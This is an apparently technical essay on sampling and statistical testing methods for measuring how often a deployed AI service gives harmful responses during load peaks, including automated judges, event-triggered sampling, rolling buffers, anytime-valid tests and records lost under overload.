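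Stratum boundaries for rare peaks should come from capacity, such as the queue length at which a filter starts to time out, rather than from equal shares of traffic. Quantile binning, a common method, would fail badly here because it gives every stratum the same number of requests. With five strata, the invented service would have 1,476,000 requests in each, and the busiest stratum would contain all 240,000 peak requests and more than a million others. With 600 reviews in each stratum, the expected number of harmful cases found is 0.49, the same as in a uniform sample.

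The operator must also record load for every request, not just the sampled ones, because the weights depend on the size of each stratum. If it keeps its logs until the end of the month, it can use the whole month's load data to set the stratum boundaries. An operator that deletes conversations after three days has to set the boundaries in advance.

### Responses from the same peak

The 0.05% chance of missing the harm assumes that every peak has the same harm rate, but real peaks may differ. Responses within one peak share the same overloaded servers, the same filter and often the same news event, so a fault that affects one response is likely to affect others.

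Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the correlation between two responses from the same peak. Suppose reviewers read $m$ responses from each peak, and each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of one peak's average includes $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each, all divided by $m^2$:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr).$$

The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence increases the variance. With 500 reviews per peak and $\rho = 0.02$, the design effect is 10.98, so the 1,500 reviews give about the same precision as 137 independent ones.

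Even a correlation as low as 0.02 can describe very uneven peaks. The correlation is about 0.02 if one peak in five has a harm rate of 2.5% and the other four have none. The average rate is still 0.5%, but the chance that all three of a month's peaks are harmless is $0.8^3$, or 51%, so about half the time the operator would read 1,500 peak responses and find no harm.

Reading more from the same peaks would hardly help. Even 5,000 reviews per peak would be equivalent to only 149 independent ones in total, because each peak can contribute at most $1/\rho$, or 50. Spreading the original 1,500 reviews over 15 peaks, at 100 each, would be equivalent to about 500 independent reviews, but would take five months at three peaks a month. Cai and Rafi similarly warn that, in experiments, dependence within clusters leaves fewer "effective" observations for estimating variances.

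For the question of whether a future peak will bring harm, the relevant sample size is the number of peaks. If three peaks have been harmless, the 95% upper bound $q$ on the chance that a peak brings harm satisfies

$$(1-q)^3 = 0.05,$$

which gives $q$ = 63%. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 29 harmless peaks in a row, or nearly ten months of monitoring. This also assumes that the peaks are independent of each other and that the reviews would have caught the harm in any peak that had it.

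A random sample from each of last month's three peaks gives a valid estimate of the harm during those peaks, whatever the correlation within them, because the estimate's validity depends only on random selection. Correlation matters when the operator treats those peaks as typical of others. The operator should then calculate its margin of error from the differences between peaks. With only three peaks, the usual multiplier of 1.96 becomes 4.3.

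### Automated judges and two-phase sampling

An automated judge that reads every response doesn't remove the need for stratified sampling, because its flags aren't harms, and estimating harms from them requires knowing the judge's errors. Judging all traffic would still have advantages. It would cover every peak without weighting requests, could free most of the human reviewers for other work, and would show immediately when the flag rate changes.

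Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). During the invented service's peaks, it flags 1,080 of the 1,200 harmful responses and 2,388 harmless ones, so 31% of its flags are right. Over the whole month, it flags 73,788 harmless responses, and only 1.4% of its flags are right.

An operator that knew both error rates could correct for them. If $f$ is the share of responses flagged, $s$ the sensitivity and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the harm rate is

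$$p = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

In peaks $f$ is 1.445%, which gives the correct harm rate of 0.5%. For the whole month $f$ is 1.0145%, and almost all of it is false alarms. Overestimating the false-alarm rate by 0.02 percentage points would make the estimated harm rate negative. The judge may also err more often in peaks. If unfamiliar questions during a crisis raised its false-alarm rate to 1.4%, a service with no harmful responses would get 3,360 peak flags, almost as many as the 3,468 it gets with 1,200 harmful responses.

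A judge's published error rates depend on the test set, so they don't show how accurate its flags will be in deployed traffic. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their judge with one person's labels for 200 responses. The judge caught 76% of the failures, and 81% of its flags were right. Those figures imply that nearly half of the test responses were failures, and that the judge flagged about 16% of the acceptable ones. In traffic where one response in 200 is harmful, far fewer than 81% of the same judge's flags would be right.

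Two-phase sampling combines the judge's coverage with the accuracy of human review. In the first phase, the judge labels every response, or a large sample. In the second, people review random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged responses, and the operator weights the results as before. The judge's label becomes another way to define strata, so its mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

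On the invented service, the judge leaves 236,532 peak responses unflagged, including 120 harmful ones. For 1,500 peak reviews, Neyman's formula assigns about 350 to flagged responses and 1,150 to unflagged ones. Unflagged responses get most of the reviews, even though nearly all of them are harmless, because they outnumber flagged responses 68 to 1 and the harms the judge misses contribute most of the uncertainty. The margin of error on the estimated number of harmful responses, which is actually 1,200, falls from about 860 without a judge to about 350 with one.

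Reviewing unflagged responses can reveal harms that the judge misses, though teams under pressure will be tempted to skip it. With this judge, skipping it makes little difference at first, lowering the estimate from 1,200 harmful responses to 1,080. But if a new kind of harm appears in peaks and the judge's sensitivity falls to 30%, reviewers who read only flagged responses would estimate 360 and might conclude that the service had become safer. The 1,150 unflagged responses in the review sample would include about four harmful ones on average, and the chance that they would include none is less than 2%.

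### Stratified importance sampling

Many judges produce a score instead of a yes/no label. Importance sampling uses the whole score to give more suspicious responses a higher chance of selection, then weights each selected response by its chance under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance. If the uniform chance is 1 in 1,000, a response whose score raises its chance to 1 in 100 counts as a tenth of a response, and one whose score lowers its chance to 1 in 10,000 counts as ten.

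Stratified importance sampling applies importance sampling separately within each stratum. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, compared it with stratification alone and importance sampling alone on six labelled datasets. They report relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of uniform sampling divided by that of the method, so a value of 2 means the method has half the mean squared error of uniform sampling. The table shows results for one sample size per dataset.

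| Dataset | Test items | Share misclassified | Reviews | Stratified only | Importance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 285 | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (handwriting) | 899 | 3.78% | 80 | Not listed | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| MNIST (handwriting) | 10,000 | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
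| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 10,000 | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Proprietary data | 342,035 | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |

The combined method beat uniform sampling every time, with the largest gains where errors were rarest. It didn't always beat importance sampling alone: on Digits it was slightly better with 40 reviews but clearly worse with 80, and on the proprietary data it was no longer ahead at 2,500 reviews. Adaptive importance sampling, which uses early labels to update the chances of selection, did better still on MNIST, reaching 10.31 with 100 reviews, while an adaptive form of stratified sampling reached only 1.02.

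The proprietary data are the closest match to the invented service, with an error rate near the service's 0.5% harm rate in peaks. But that error rate is 27 times the service's monthly harm rate, and all six tests used classifiers with a known right answer for every item. The method divides reviews between strata in proportion to traffic, so an operator looking for a harm that occurs only in peaks would need to raise the share of reviews given to peaks.

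Liu and colleagues are more sceptical of weighting individual responses. They adapted an existing method of this kind to language models that write out their answers, and it did no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. Questions with wrong scores got a low chance of selection and a very large weight. Their own method uses scores only to form strata and divide the reviews, and it needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. The disagreement may come from the scores, which Marsigli and Lopez de Haro took from the classifier under test and Liu and colleagues took from a smaller model, for which the difficult questions were not always the same.

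The source of the score matters even more for harms that occur only at peak load. If a safety filter times out under load, the model's own uncertainty is unlikely to show which answers were sent unfiltered. A record of whether the filter ran would be a much better guide.

### Methods for estimating rare model outputs

Researchers have also developed ways to estimate how often a model produces very rare outputs without waiting for them to occur. For some harms, these methods are an alternative to sampling live peaks.

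Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the worst results of a large deployment from a small test. They first estimate, for each test query, the probability $p$ that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. They convert this to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and use a result from extreme value theory. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ falls roughly in a straight line:

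$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Each forecast fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of queries. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts made from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the true risk for 90,000 queries.

Other methods estimate the chance of a rare response to one fixed prompt. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of importance sampling, which makes unusual completions more likely and then corrects for this with weights. The paper demonstrates the method on a small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model's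 probabilities unchanged. The software pauses many half-written responses at set points, copies those that seem to be heading towards the harm and drops some of the ordinary ones. Each copy carries a share of the original's weight, so the final estimate stays unbiased. The paper notes that reliably estimating a probability of about 1 in 100,000 by plain repetition may take a million responses.

All of these methods estimate a probability under the conditions of the test. Jones and colleagues state that they study changes in the number of queries, not the kind. Their forecasts therefore suit harms that occur at a constant rate per request and become visible only because there are so many requests. Broadwater and Broadwater likewise define their failure probability for a fixed model, fixed settings and a fixed way of judging. If these tests run on idle servers, more computation gives a more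 precise estimate of the harm rate at low load. That rate can be zero for a service that is dangerous at peak load, such as the one whose safety filter times out.

An operator could still use these methods for harms that occur only at peak load by running them on an overloaded copy of the service, like the one needed to compare the same prompts at low and high load. Jones and colleagues' approach seems the easiest to adapt, since it can estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful response by sending the query repeatedly and counting how many responses are harmful. Methods that pause and copy half-written responses are harder to adapt because they change how the server batches its work, and batching may be part of the effect the operator wants to measure.

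## Sampling triggered by events

The trigger for event-driven sampling has to fire during a load peak, using only the measurements taken so far. An operator that stores every request of the month, along with the load at the time, doesn't need to detect peaks as they happen because it can divide the requests into strata afterwards.

Because of this handicap, an operator with complete records and no hurry should probably stratify instead. But some operators delete conversations within hours to protect their users, or never store them. Some evidence can also be collected only during the peak. Test prompts, for example, measure an overloaded system only if they arrive while it is overloaded. And an operator that wants to cut a harmful peak short needs results before it ends.

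### Starting, stopping and looking back

A basic version has five steps:

1. Measure a signal every minute, such as the typical wait for an answer.
2. Start intensive sampling when the signal rises above an upper threshold, say 20 seconds.
3. Stop when it falls below a lower threshold, say 8 seconds.
4. Keep a rolling buffer of the last 30 minutes of records, overwriting the oldest, and sample from it when the trigger fires.
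5. Store each sampled response with its inclusion probability and the reason for selecting it.

The gap between the thresholds keeps sampling from switching on and off repeatedly. With a single threshold of 20 seconds, this would happen whenever the wait hovered between 19 and 21 seconds.

If each event leads to 500 reviews, a false start wastes about 17 hours of reviewers' time. A month has 43,200 minutes, so a signal that crosses the threshold by chance in one minute out of a thousand would cause about 43 false starts and 21,600 reviews. Requiring the signal to stay high for five minutes would remove most of these false starts but also delay every genuine start by five minutes.

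Nobody knows in advance how long a peak will last, so it is hard to choose a sampling rate that yields 500 responses. Reservoir sampling solves this by keeping the first 500 responses, then adding the $n$th response with probability $500/n$ in place of a randomly chosen member of the sample. If the peak ends after 80,000 responses, each had a 1 in 160 chance of being in the final sample. If a routine sample also draws 1 in 5,000 responses at all hours, the chance of being in at least one of the samples is about 1 in 155, and the weights should use that figure.

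Like poorly chosen strata, a signal that becomes less accurate makes the weighted estimates noisier but doesn't bias them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) reports this for a system that uses a model's scores to set how likely each piece of content is to be sampled.

*Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* (2026) notes that software monitoring tools typically discard the reason for selecting a record once they have selected it. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real long-running conversations, handles this better by labeling each sampled message with the group it came from. The researchers never update that label, even when later checks contradict it, so anyone can audit how the sample came about.

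### Which signal to watch

The choice of signal determines which peaks the operator will sample.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request volume | A surge in demand, almost at once | Capacity lost at normal traffic, and the backlog after a surge |
| Queue length | Overload and backlog, whatever the cause | Requests that the system drops instead of queuing |
| Delay | Overload as users experience it | Overload that a faster substitute model conceals |
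| Fallback rate | Answers from a weaker model | Harms with any other cause |
| Safeguard timeouts | Answers that no filter checked | Harms with any other cause |
| Complaints | Harms that nobody anticipated | Harms that users don't notice or report |

*TrajectoryDB* (2026), a proposal for a database of AI agent activity, adds retries, rate-limit events and error codes as signals that can trigger alerts.

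Request volume is the easiest signal to obtain, but a trigger based on it stops sampling too early. In the earlier example of forty people answering requests, the trigger would have switched off when arrivals returned to normal. The queue was longest at that point, and half of all the waiting was still to come.

The overload can outlast its cause indefinitely. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another process cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to fail, the senders retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When capacity returns to 1,000, the service is still overloaded, so the retries continue. A trigger that counted only new requests would register 700 throughout and never fire. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by researchers at Amazon,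 describes such failures as rare because existing protections prevent or mitigate the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. Queue length is a safer signal for both cases because it stays high until the backlog clears.

If the operator already suspects a mechanism, it can do better by watching that mechanism directly. In the invented service, the safety filter times out on half of peak responses. All 1,200 harmful responses are among the 120,000 that went out unfiltered, so 1% of those are harmful. Reviewing 1,500 of them would find 15 cases on average, twice as many as reviewing 1,500 peak responses at random. Watching for timeouts is often practical because such filters usually run separately from the model. But a trigger tied to one mechanism won't fire for any other. An operator can watch several signals at once, preferably with a separate review budget for each, so that a faulty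 trigger cannot use up all the reviewers' time.

### Complaints and the harm rate

Suppose users of the invented service complain about 10% of harmful peak responses and 0.1% of harmless ones. Staff would then have 120 harmful responses and 239 harmless ones to read, which would take about 12 hours. A random sample of 359 peak responses would be expected to include only about two harmful ones. But a third of the responses that draw complaints are harmful, compared with 0.5% of all peak responses, so an operator that treated them as typical would overstate the harm rate by a factor of about 67.

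To correct this, the operator needs a random sample of the peak responses that nobody complained about. That group contains the other 1,080 harmful responses, which make up 0.45% of it. The operator can then weight the responses with and without complaints by their inclusion probabilities, as it would for responses that an automated judge did and didn't flag.

There is little public data on how complaints skew a sample, but other user reactions can skew one. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a dataset in which people rated several answers and chose one to continue with. The chosen answers had an average rating of 81.7, and the rest averaged 54.1. A sample of only the chosen answers would make the models look much better than they were, and a sample of answers that drew complaints would presumably make them look worse.

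Using complaints to decide when to sample creates a similar bias, even if staff then sample at random. If one peak in five has a harm rate of 2.5% and the others have none, complaints will probably trigger sampling only in the harmful peaks. Staff would then estimate a peak harm rate of 2.5%, although the average over all peaks is 0.5%. Weighting can correct this bias only if responses in the other peaks also had some chance of selection.

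### Losing the start of a peak

A trigger does not fire immediately, because the software may average the signal over several minutes or wait to see whether a rise persists. A trigger based on hourly counts would be slower still. If load peaked from noon to 2 pm, this trigger could not fire until 1 pm, halfway through the peak.

Suppose sampling starts 15 minutes into a two-hour peak on the invented service. It misses an eighth of the peak, or 10,000 of 80,000 requests. If harm is spread evenly, it also misses 50 of 400 harmful responses. This hardly affects detection, because the operator can draw its 500 reviews from the other 70,000 responses. The estimated number of harmful responses would be an eighth too low, but the operator could correct it by assuming the harm rate was the same in the first 15 minutes.

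If harms are concentrated at the start of a peak, sampling that begins later can badly underestimate the harm rate. When traffic surges, an operator may start extra servers, and the system is under the most strain until they are ready. Suppose this takes ten minutes and all 400 of the peak's harmful responses occur in that time. The harm rate is then 6% for ten minutes and zero for the rest of the peak. Sampling that starts after 15 minutes would miss every case. After three such peaks, the operator would have 1,500 harmless reviews, which would seem to show that the peak harm rate is below 0.2%, even though each peak produced 400 harmful responses.

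A 30-minute rolling buffer fixes this, because when the trigger fires at 12:15, the buffer holds 12,500 records going back to 11:45. Someone reviewing a random 100 of them would have a 96% chance of finding at least one harmful response. At 10 kilobytes a record, the buffer takes up about 125 megabytes, which is trivial for a service of this size. It also exposes less of users' conversations than a month of stored logs, since it deletes nearly everything within half an hour.

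A buffer doesn't help with test prompts, because an operator can't send them after the fact. One that relies on them has to run some all the time or start before foreseeable events, such as a product launch or an election. People who sample rivers during storms also have to start early enough to catch the first rise of the water.

### Keeping records after the outcome is known

Software engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for years. A large online service runs many programs on many machines, and a trace records one request's path through them. Storing every trace is usually too expensive. *Sampling*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such data, distinguishes two ways to decide which traces to keep.

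Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace when the request arrives, usually by keeping a fixed percentage at random. It is simple and uses few resources, but it can miss requests that later go wrong. It also mostly keeps near-duplicates. In a benchmark system used by *Gleaner* (2026), the most common 24.3% of paths accounted for 82.3% of traces. Tail-based sampling waits until the request is complete, so it can keep every trace with an error or a long delay. However, all the traces have to reach a central collector before it can discard any. OpenTelemetry warns that a collector that can't keep up may have to switch to a simpler method.

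Retroactive sampling avoids most of that overhead by leaving the records where they are. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called Hindsight and compares it to a dashboard camera that saves its recent footage after a jolt. Each machine writes its part of every trace to a buffer in its own memory. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or a long queue, Hindsight follows pointers from machine to machine to collect the parts of that trace, and the machines overwrite everything else.

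Hindsight was tested on a simulated service with 93 components, modelled on data from the Chinese company Alibaba. A random 1% of requests were marked as the rare cases to catch. Head sampling at 1% caught about 1% of them. Tail-based sampling caught nearly all of them at 1,000 requests a second, but only 71% at 2,000 and 28% at 3,000, because the collector could not keep up. Hindsight caught 99% to 100% at every load, up to about 14,000 requests a second, and lowered the service's maximum throughput by less than 3.5%.

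In this test, the software marked the rare requests for Hindsight, so the results show that Hindsight can keep the right records under load once something has identified them. Identifying them is the harder part for AI systems. Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to problems with symptoms that a program can detect, and many harmful answers have no such symptoms. A trigger can usually detect only the conditions in which harm is more likely, so a person or an automated judge still has to read the answers.

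Another test of Hindsight is closer to the problem of harm at peak load. A file storage system received a burst of ten slow requests, and Hindsight was set to save the previous ten requests whenever the wait in the queue became extreme. It captured all ten slow requests, along with 17 others. An ordinary trigger would have kept only the requests that waited a long time and missed the slow ones that delayed them.

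With a short buffer, Hindsight loses many traces if the trigger fires late. With 100 megabytes per machine, it kept more than 90% of the marked traces when the trigger was up to three seconds late, but less than 20% when it was 6.4 seconds late. The default buffer of one gigabyte holds only about a minute of traces because they are so detailed. Records of AI conversations are much smaller, so a 30-minute buffer is realistic. When Zhang and colleagues added a faulty trigger that fired on half of all requests, Hindsight still kept nearly all the traces from two triggers that fired rarely, because it gives each trigger its own share of capacity.

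### The random baseline

The operator should always keep sampling at a low random rate, however good the trigger is. If the invented service's baseline is 1 in 5,000 requests, that produces 1,476 reviews a month. Adding 500 from each of the three peaks brings the total to about 3,000.

The baseline lets reviewers compare peaks with normal hours. Finding eight harmful responses among the 1,500 from triggered periods wouldn't by itself show that load matters, because harm might be just as common at other times. The baseline contains about 1,428 responses from normal hours, and reviewers might find no harmful ones among them. If load made no difference and the cases were independent, the chance that all eight would come from triggered periods is only about 1 in 200.

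The baseline also covers peaks that the trigger misses, though thinly. If the trigger misses one of the three peaks, the baseline includes only 16 responses from it, and the chance that any of them is harmful is about 8%. At one missed peak a month, the operator would wait about 13 months on average for the first harmful response. The conditions behind the harm show up much sooner. If the filter is timing out on half of responses, about eight of the 16 records will show that it didn't run, provided the operator stores the filter's status with each response. A cluster of such records outside any triggered period strongly suggests that the trigger uses the wrong signal.

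Published work from several fields supports this arrangement. *RealCompanion* has one sample proportional to traffic and another enriched with messages of special interest. Its researchers use only the proportional sample to calculate rates that describe the traffic, since rates from simply pooling the two samples would describe neither group. *UniSage* (2025), a tail-based sampler for software traces, acknowledges that its method is "inherently biased toward informative samples" and suggests combining it with random head sampling.

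In machine learning, *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022; first posted in 2021) also combined a trigger based on unusual inputs with a minimum rate of routine checks. The combination scored best in 19 of 24 comparisons, while a policy that used only the trigger scored on average 62% worse than the best. The researchers assumed that a model's accuracy changes gradually, over days or weeks, so their results are weak evidence of how well the combination would work during two-hour peaks.

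### Testing after every peak

Event-driven sampling produces a new set of results after each peak, and the operator will want to know whether any of them is cause for alarm. The obvious approach is to run a statistical test each time, at the usual 5% level. If nothing is wrong, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so over 20 independent peaks the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

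Testing each peak at the 0.25% level would keep the total chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but only for 20 peaks, or less than seven months at three peaks a month. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm if the operator keeps repeating it.

Control charts, which factories have used for about a century, allow some false alarms but limit how often they occur. The operator plots each result against limits calculated from periods when everything was normal. With the traditional limits of three standard deviations and normally distributed results, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 points, or about once in ten years at three peaks a month. Because this rule judges each point separately, it is slow to detect small changes. Cumulative charts such as Page–Hinkley detect them sooner by adding up deviations from the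 expected level and raising an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit. Both types need data from normal periods to set their limits, and a service with three peaks a month collects that data slowly.

Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks at the results. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain them as a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. Suppose the claim is that at most 0.1% of peak responses are harmful, and the operator bets that the rate is 0.5%. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. After each review it multiplies this by

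$$\frac{0.005}{0.001} = 5 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{0.995}{0.999} \approx 0.996,$$

depending on whether the response was harmful or harmless. If the true rate is 0.1%, the wealth stays the same on average, since $0.001 \times 5 + 0.999 \times 0.996 \approx 1$. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore raise an alarm at 20 and keep its false-alarm risk below 5% forever. On the invented service, eight harmful responses in 1,500 reviews would take the wealth to nearly 1,000.

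*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that an operator can check such a test after every prediction, or when an outside event triggers a check, without causing more false alarms. The test therefore suits event-driven sampling. The paper also warns that a badly chosen bet can make the test useless. If the operator had bet on a harm rate of 5%, the wealth would tend towards zero at the true rate of 0.5%, even though 0.5% is five times the permitted level.

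*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared the approaches on detecting when the automated judge used to monitor a language-model product has itself changed. The judge kept re-scoring a fixed set of 200 items that people had already labelled. Each method ran on 60 simulated streams for each of two datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. When nothing had changed, an ordinary test repeated after every new score raised a false alarm on 75% of the answer streams and 67% of the summary streams. An anytime-valid test did so on 3%. A Page–Hinkley chart also kept false alarms low, at 8% and 3%, but it detected a switch to a slightly more lenient judge in only 8% and 40% of streams, compared with 97% and 83% for the anytime-valid test.

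Li also tried using the accumulated evidence as a trigger, so that an expensive judge checked responses at a fixed minimum rate that rose as the evidence approached the alarm level. This method found large declines in quality at roughly a quarter of the cost of checking everything, but it took longer. For the faintest declines, it only matched a constant rate with the same budget. On the invented service, a human-reviewed baseline of 16 responses per peak would be far too small to set off such a trigger in time, so the trigger would need an automated judge that covers much more of the traffic.

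Li's paper is a single-author preprint, and its streams suit the method because the software drew the labelled items at random, which makes the scores independent in the way the theory requires. Real data can behave very differently. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied a related kind of detector to real streams of forecasts, and the detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested.

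Peaks could cause the same trouble, because responses from one peak tend to go wrong together. Suppose one peak in 25 has a harm rate of 2.5% and the others have none, so the average is exactly the permitted 0.1%. With 500 reviews per peak, the betting test above would raise an alarm more than a quarter of the time, instead of 5%. The operator would probably welcome that alarm but would be wrong to conclude from it that the average was too high. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* recommends publishing the number of alarms on clean data next to any claim of anytime validity. An operator could count these alarms by replaying its test on stored results from peaks that a thorough review had found harmless.

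## When monitoring itself fails at peak load

An operator can replay a test only on records it still has, and it is most likely to lose records during peaks. Monitoring often runs on the same machines and networks as the service, so a surge that overloads one tends to overload the other. Engineers usually protect the service first, which is sensible because users need an answer more than the operator needs a complete log, but this may leave the operator with the least complete records of the hours when the most harm occurs.

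AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud business, described how its monitoring failed during an outage on 7 December 2021. At 7:30 am Pacific time, an automated attempt to add capacity set off a surge of connections that overwhelmed the devices linking the company's internal network to its main one. Monitoring ran on the internal network, so the operations team lost its real-time data and had to work from logs. The devices did not fully recover until 2:22 pm, and AWS blamed the slow repair partly on the missing data. It also failed to capture a small amount of the monitoring data it collects for customers. Customers had trouble opening support cases from 7:33 am to 2:25 pm, so AWS could not easily rely on their complaints instead. An AI service that monitors itself over a shared network could fail in the same way, although the report describes no AI failure and the surge came from AWS's own software.

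### Where records go missing

An overloaded server may drop log messages to keep answering requests, or overwrite them before another machine collects them. Operators also choose to keep fewer records. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google did this when tracing requests through its services. On a web search cluster, tracing every request raised the average response time by 16%, while tracing one in 16 made no clear difference. Dapper at first traced one request in 1,024 across all services. When the paper was published, Google was introducing a version designed to collect a set number of traces per unit of time, so that the sampling rate would fall as traffic rose.

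With a target of 100 traces an hour, such a system would trace 1 in 100 of the invented service's normal requests and 1 in 400 of its peak requests. Dapper stores the sampling probability with each trace, so analysts can weight the results correctly. Sigelman and colleagues argue that low sampling rates miss little of importance on busy services, because a notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. That is probably true of slow database calls, but the invented service has only 1,200 harmful responses a month. Tracing 1 in 1,024 requests would record about 1.2 of them on average, with a 31% chance of recording none. Tracing 1 in 4,096 would raise that chance to 75%. Dapper also omits the content of requests by default, to protect privacy, so a trace might show that a filter timed out but not what the model wrote.

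Collection can be delayed even after the server has written a record. Dapper's collecting program runs at the lowest priority, so on a busy machine it has to wait. Most traces reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% could take many hours. The paper does not report whether those delays happened at busy times.

Quotas cause a similar loss. Microsoft's Foundry platform can run automated evaluations on a sample of an AI agent's responses, but skips further runs once it reaches an hourly limit. The default limit is 100, according to Microsoft's *Monitor agents with the Agent Monitoring Dashboard*. In an older version, operators could set a sampling percentage and an hourly maximum of up to 1,000, according to Microsoft's *Continuously evaluate your AI agents (preview) (classic)*.

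A quota of 100 reviews an hour covers 1% of the example service's normal requests but only 0.25% of its peak requests. The timing of the reviews may be a bigger problem than the lower percentage. If the software samples 1% of responses until it reaches the quota, the quota lasts a full hour at normal load but runs out after 15 minutes at peak load. Responses in the remaining 45 minutes cannot be selected, so weighting the sample cannot correct for their absence. An overload that builds slowly could do most of its harm during that time. Reservoir sampling over each hour would give every response in that hour the same chance of review, but the operator would have to store the candidates until the hour ended.

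An automated judge that times out can make a peak look safer than a quiet hour. The judge in the earlier example, which catches 90% of harmful responses, flags 1% of responses in normal hours and 1.4% in peaks. If it times out on half of the peak responses and the software counts every unflagged response as harmless, the peak flag rate falls to 0.7%. Staff then see flags become less common just as the harm begins. Operators can't assume that the software will fill in the missing labels later. According to an answer on a Microsoft question-and-answer page, Foundry does not automatically retry failed rows in an evaluation run, so the operator has to find and rerun them.

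Human reviewers fall behind too. If the same judge never timed out, it would produce 100 flags in a normal hour and 578 in a peak hour. Four reviewers on duty around the clock, each taking two minutes per flag, can clear 120 an hour, so a two-hour peak leaves them 916 flags behind. If they read the oldest first, a flag from the end of the peak waits nearly eight hours. If they read the newest first and the operator deletes conversations after a day, they reach only about half of the backlog before it is deleted, and the flags they miss are from the start of the peak. Reviewers in a hurry probably also make more mistakes.

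### Coordinated omission

Test software can miss the worst results even when it keeps every record. A typical load tester sends a request and waits for the answer before sending the next one, so if the server stalls, the tester never sends the requests that would have waited longest. *Coordinated Omission* (Tene, 2013), a post to an engineers' discussion group, explains why this matters more than ordinary data loss. A tester that waits omits mainly the bad measurements, whereas discarding three million of five million measurements at random would hardly change the results.

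*How NOT to Measure Latency* (Tene, 2015) describes a server that receives 100 requests a second and answers each in one millisecond. After 100 seconds, it freezes for another 100 seconds. A tester that waits for each answer before sending the next request records 10,000 fast answers and one very slow one. Users who did not wait for each other would have sent another 10,000 requests during the freeze, with delays spread evenly between almost zero and 100 seconds.

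| | Tester that waits | Requests sent on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 10,001 | 20,000 |
| Share slower than one millisecond | 0.01% | 50% |
| Average delay | 11 milliseconds | 25 seconds |
| Delay that a quarter of requests exceed | 1 millisecond | 50 seconds |

The errors in real tests can be just as large. Tene examined published results for a piece of logging software, in which ten calls had each taken more than half a second. He estimated that the tester had failed to send about 5,350 other calls during those stalls. By that estimate, the delay that one call in 10,000 exceeds was at least 35,000 times longer than the published figure, though he had to assume how often the tester sent calls. *Coordinated Omission in NoSQL Database Benchmarking* uses a one-second stall to demonstrate the same fault in YCSB, a widely used database benchmark, and traces the fault to the benchmark's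 fixed number of simulated users, who each wait for a response before making another request.

In the discussion that followed Tene's post, Vladimir Sitnikov pointed out that a tester that waits for each answer is realistic if the real system has only one user, who also waits. Engineers call such a system closed. In an open system, new requests arrive even if earlier ones are unfinished, so a queue can form. Brooker (2023), on an engineering blog, warns that a closed test of an open service can greatly underestimate its longest delays. A public chatbot is mostly open, because its users don't know how many others are waiting.

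Monitoring software can have the same fault, as Tene notes, and can then miss harms as well as delays. Suppose an operator's test program is set to send the invented service a prompt every ten seconds, but waits for each answer before sending the next prompt. In normal hours it sends 360 prompts an hour. If answers take a minute during peaks, it sends only 60 an hour, so over the month's six peak hours it sends 360 prompts instead of 2,160. The chance that it finds no harmful answer rises from almost zero to 16%. The program should send its prompts on schedule even if earlier answers have not arrived, and record unanswered prompts separately.

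### What missing records do to a conclusion

Suppose the operator loses 30% of its peak records, and 0.5% of the rest are harmful. Those records establish that at least 0.7 × 0.5%, or 0.35%, of all peak responses were harmful. The missing responses might all be harmless or all harmful. If $m$ is the share missing and $r$ the harm rate among the rest, the true rate $p$ satisfies

$$(1-m)\,r \;\le\; p \;\le\; (1-m)\,r + m.$$

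Here $p$ lies between 0.35% and 30.35%. The upper end is implausible, but ruling it out requires some knowledge of the missing records. Reading more of the surviving records doesn't narrow the range, because its width always equals the share of records missing. Without knowing anything about the missing records, the operator could show that the peak rate was below 1% only if it had lost no more than about 0.5% of its peak records.

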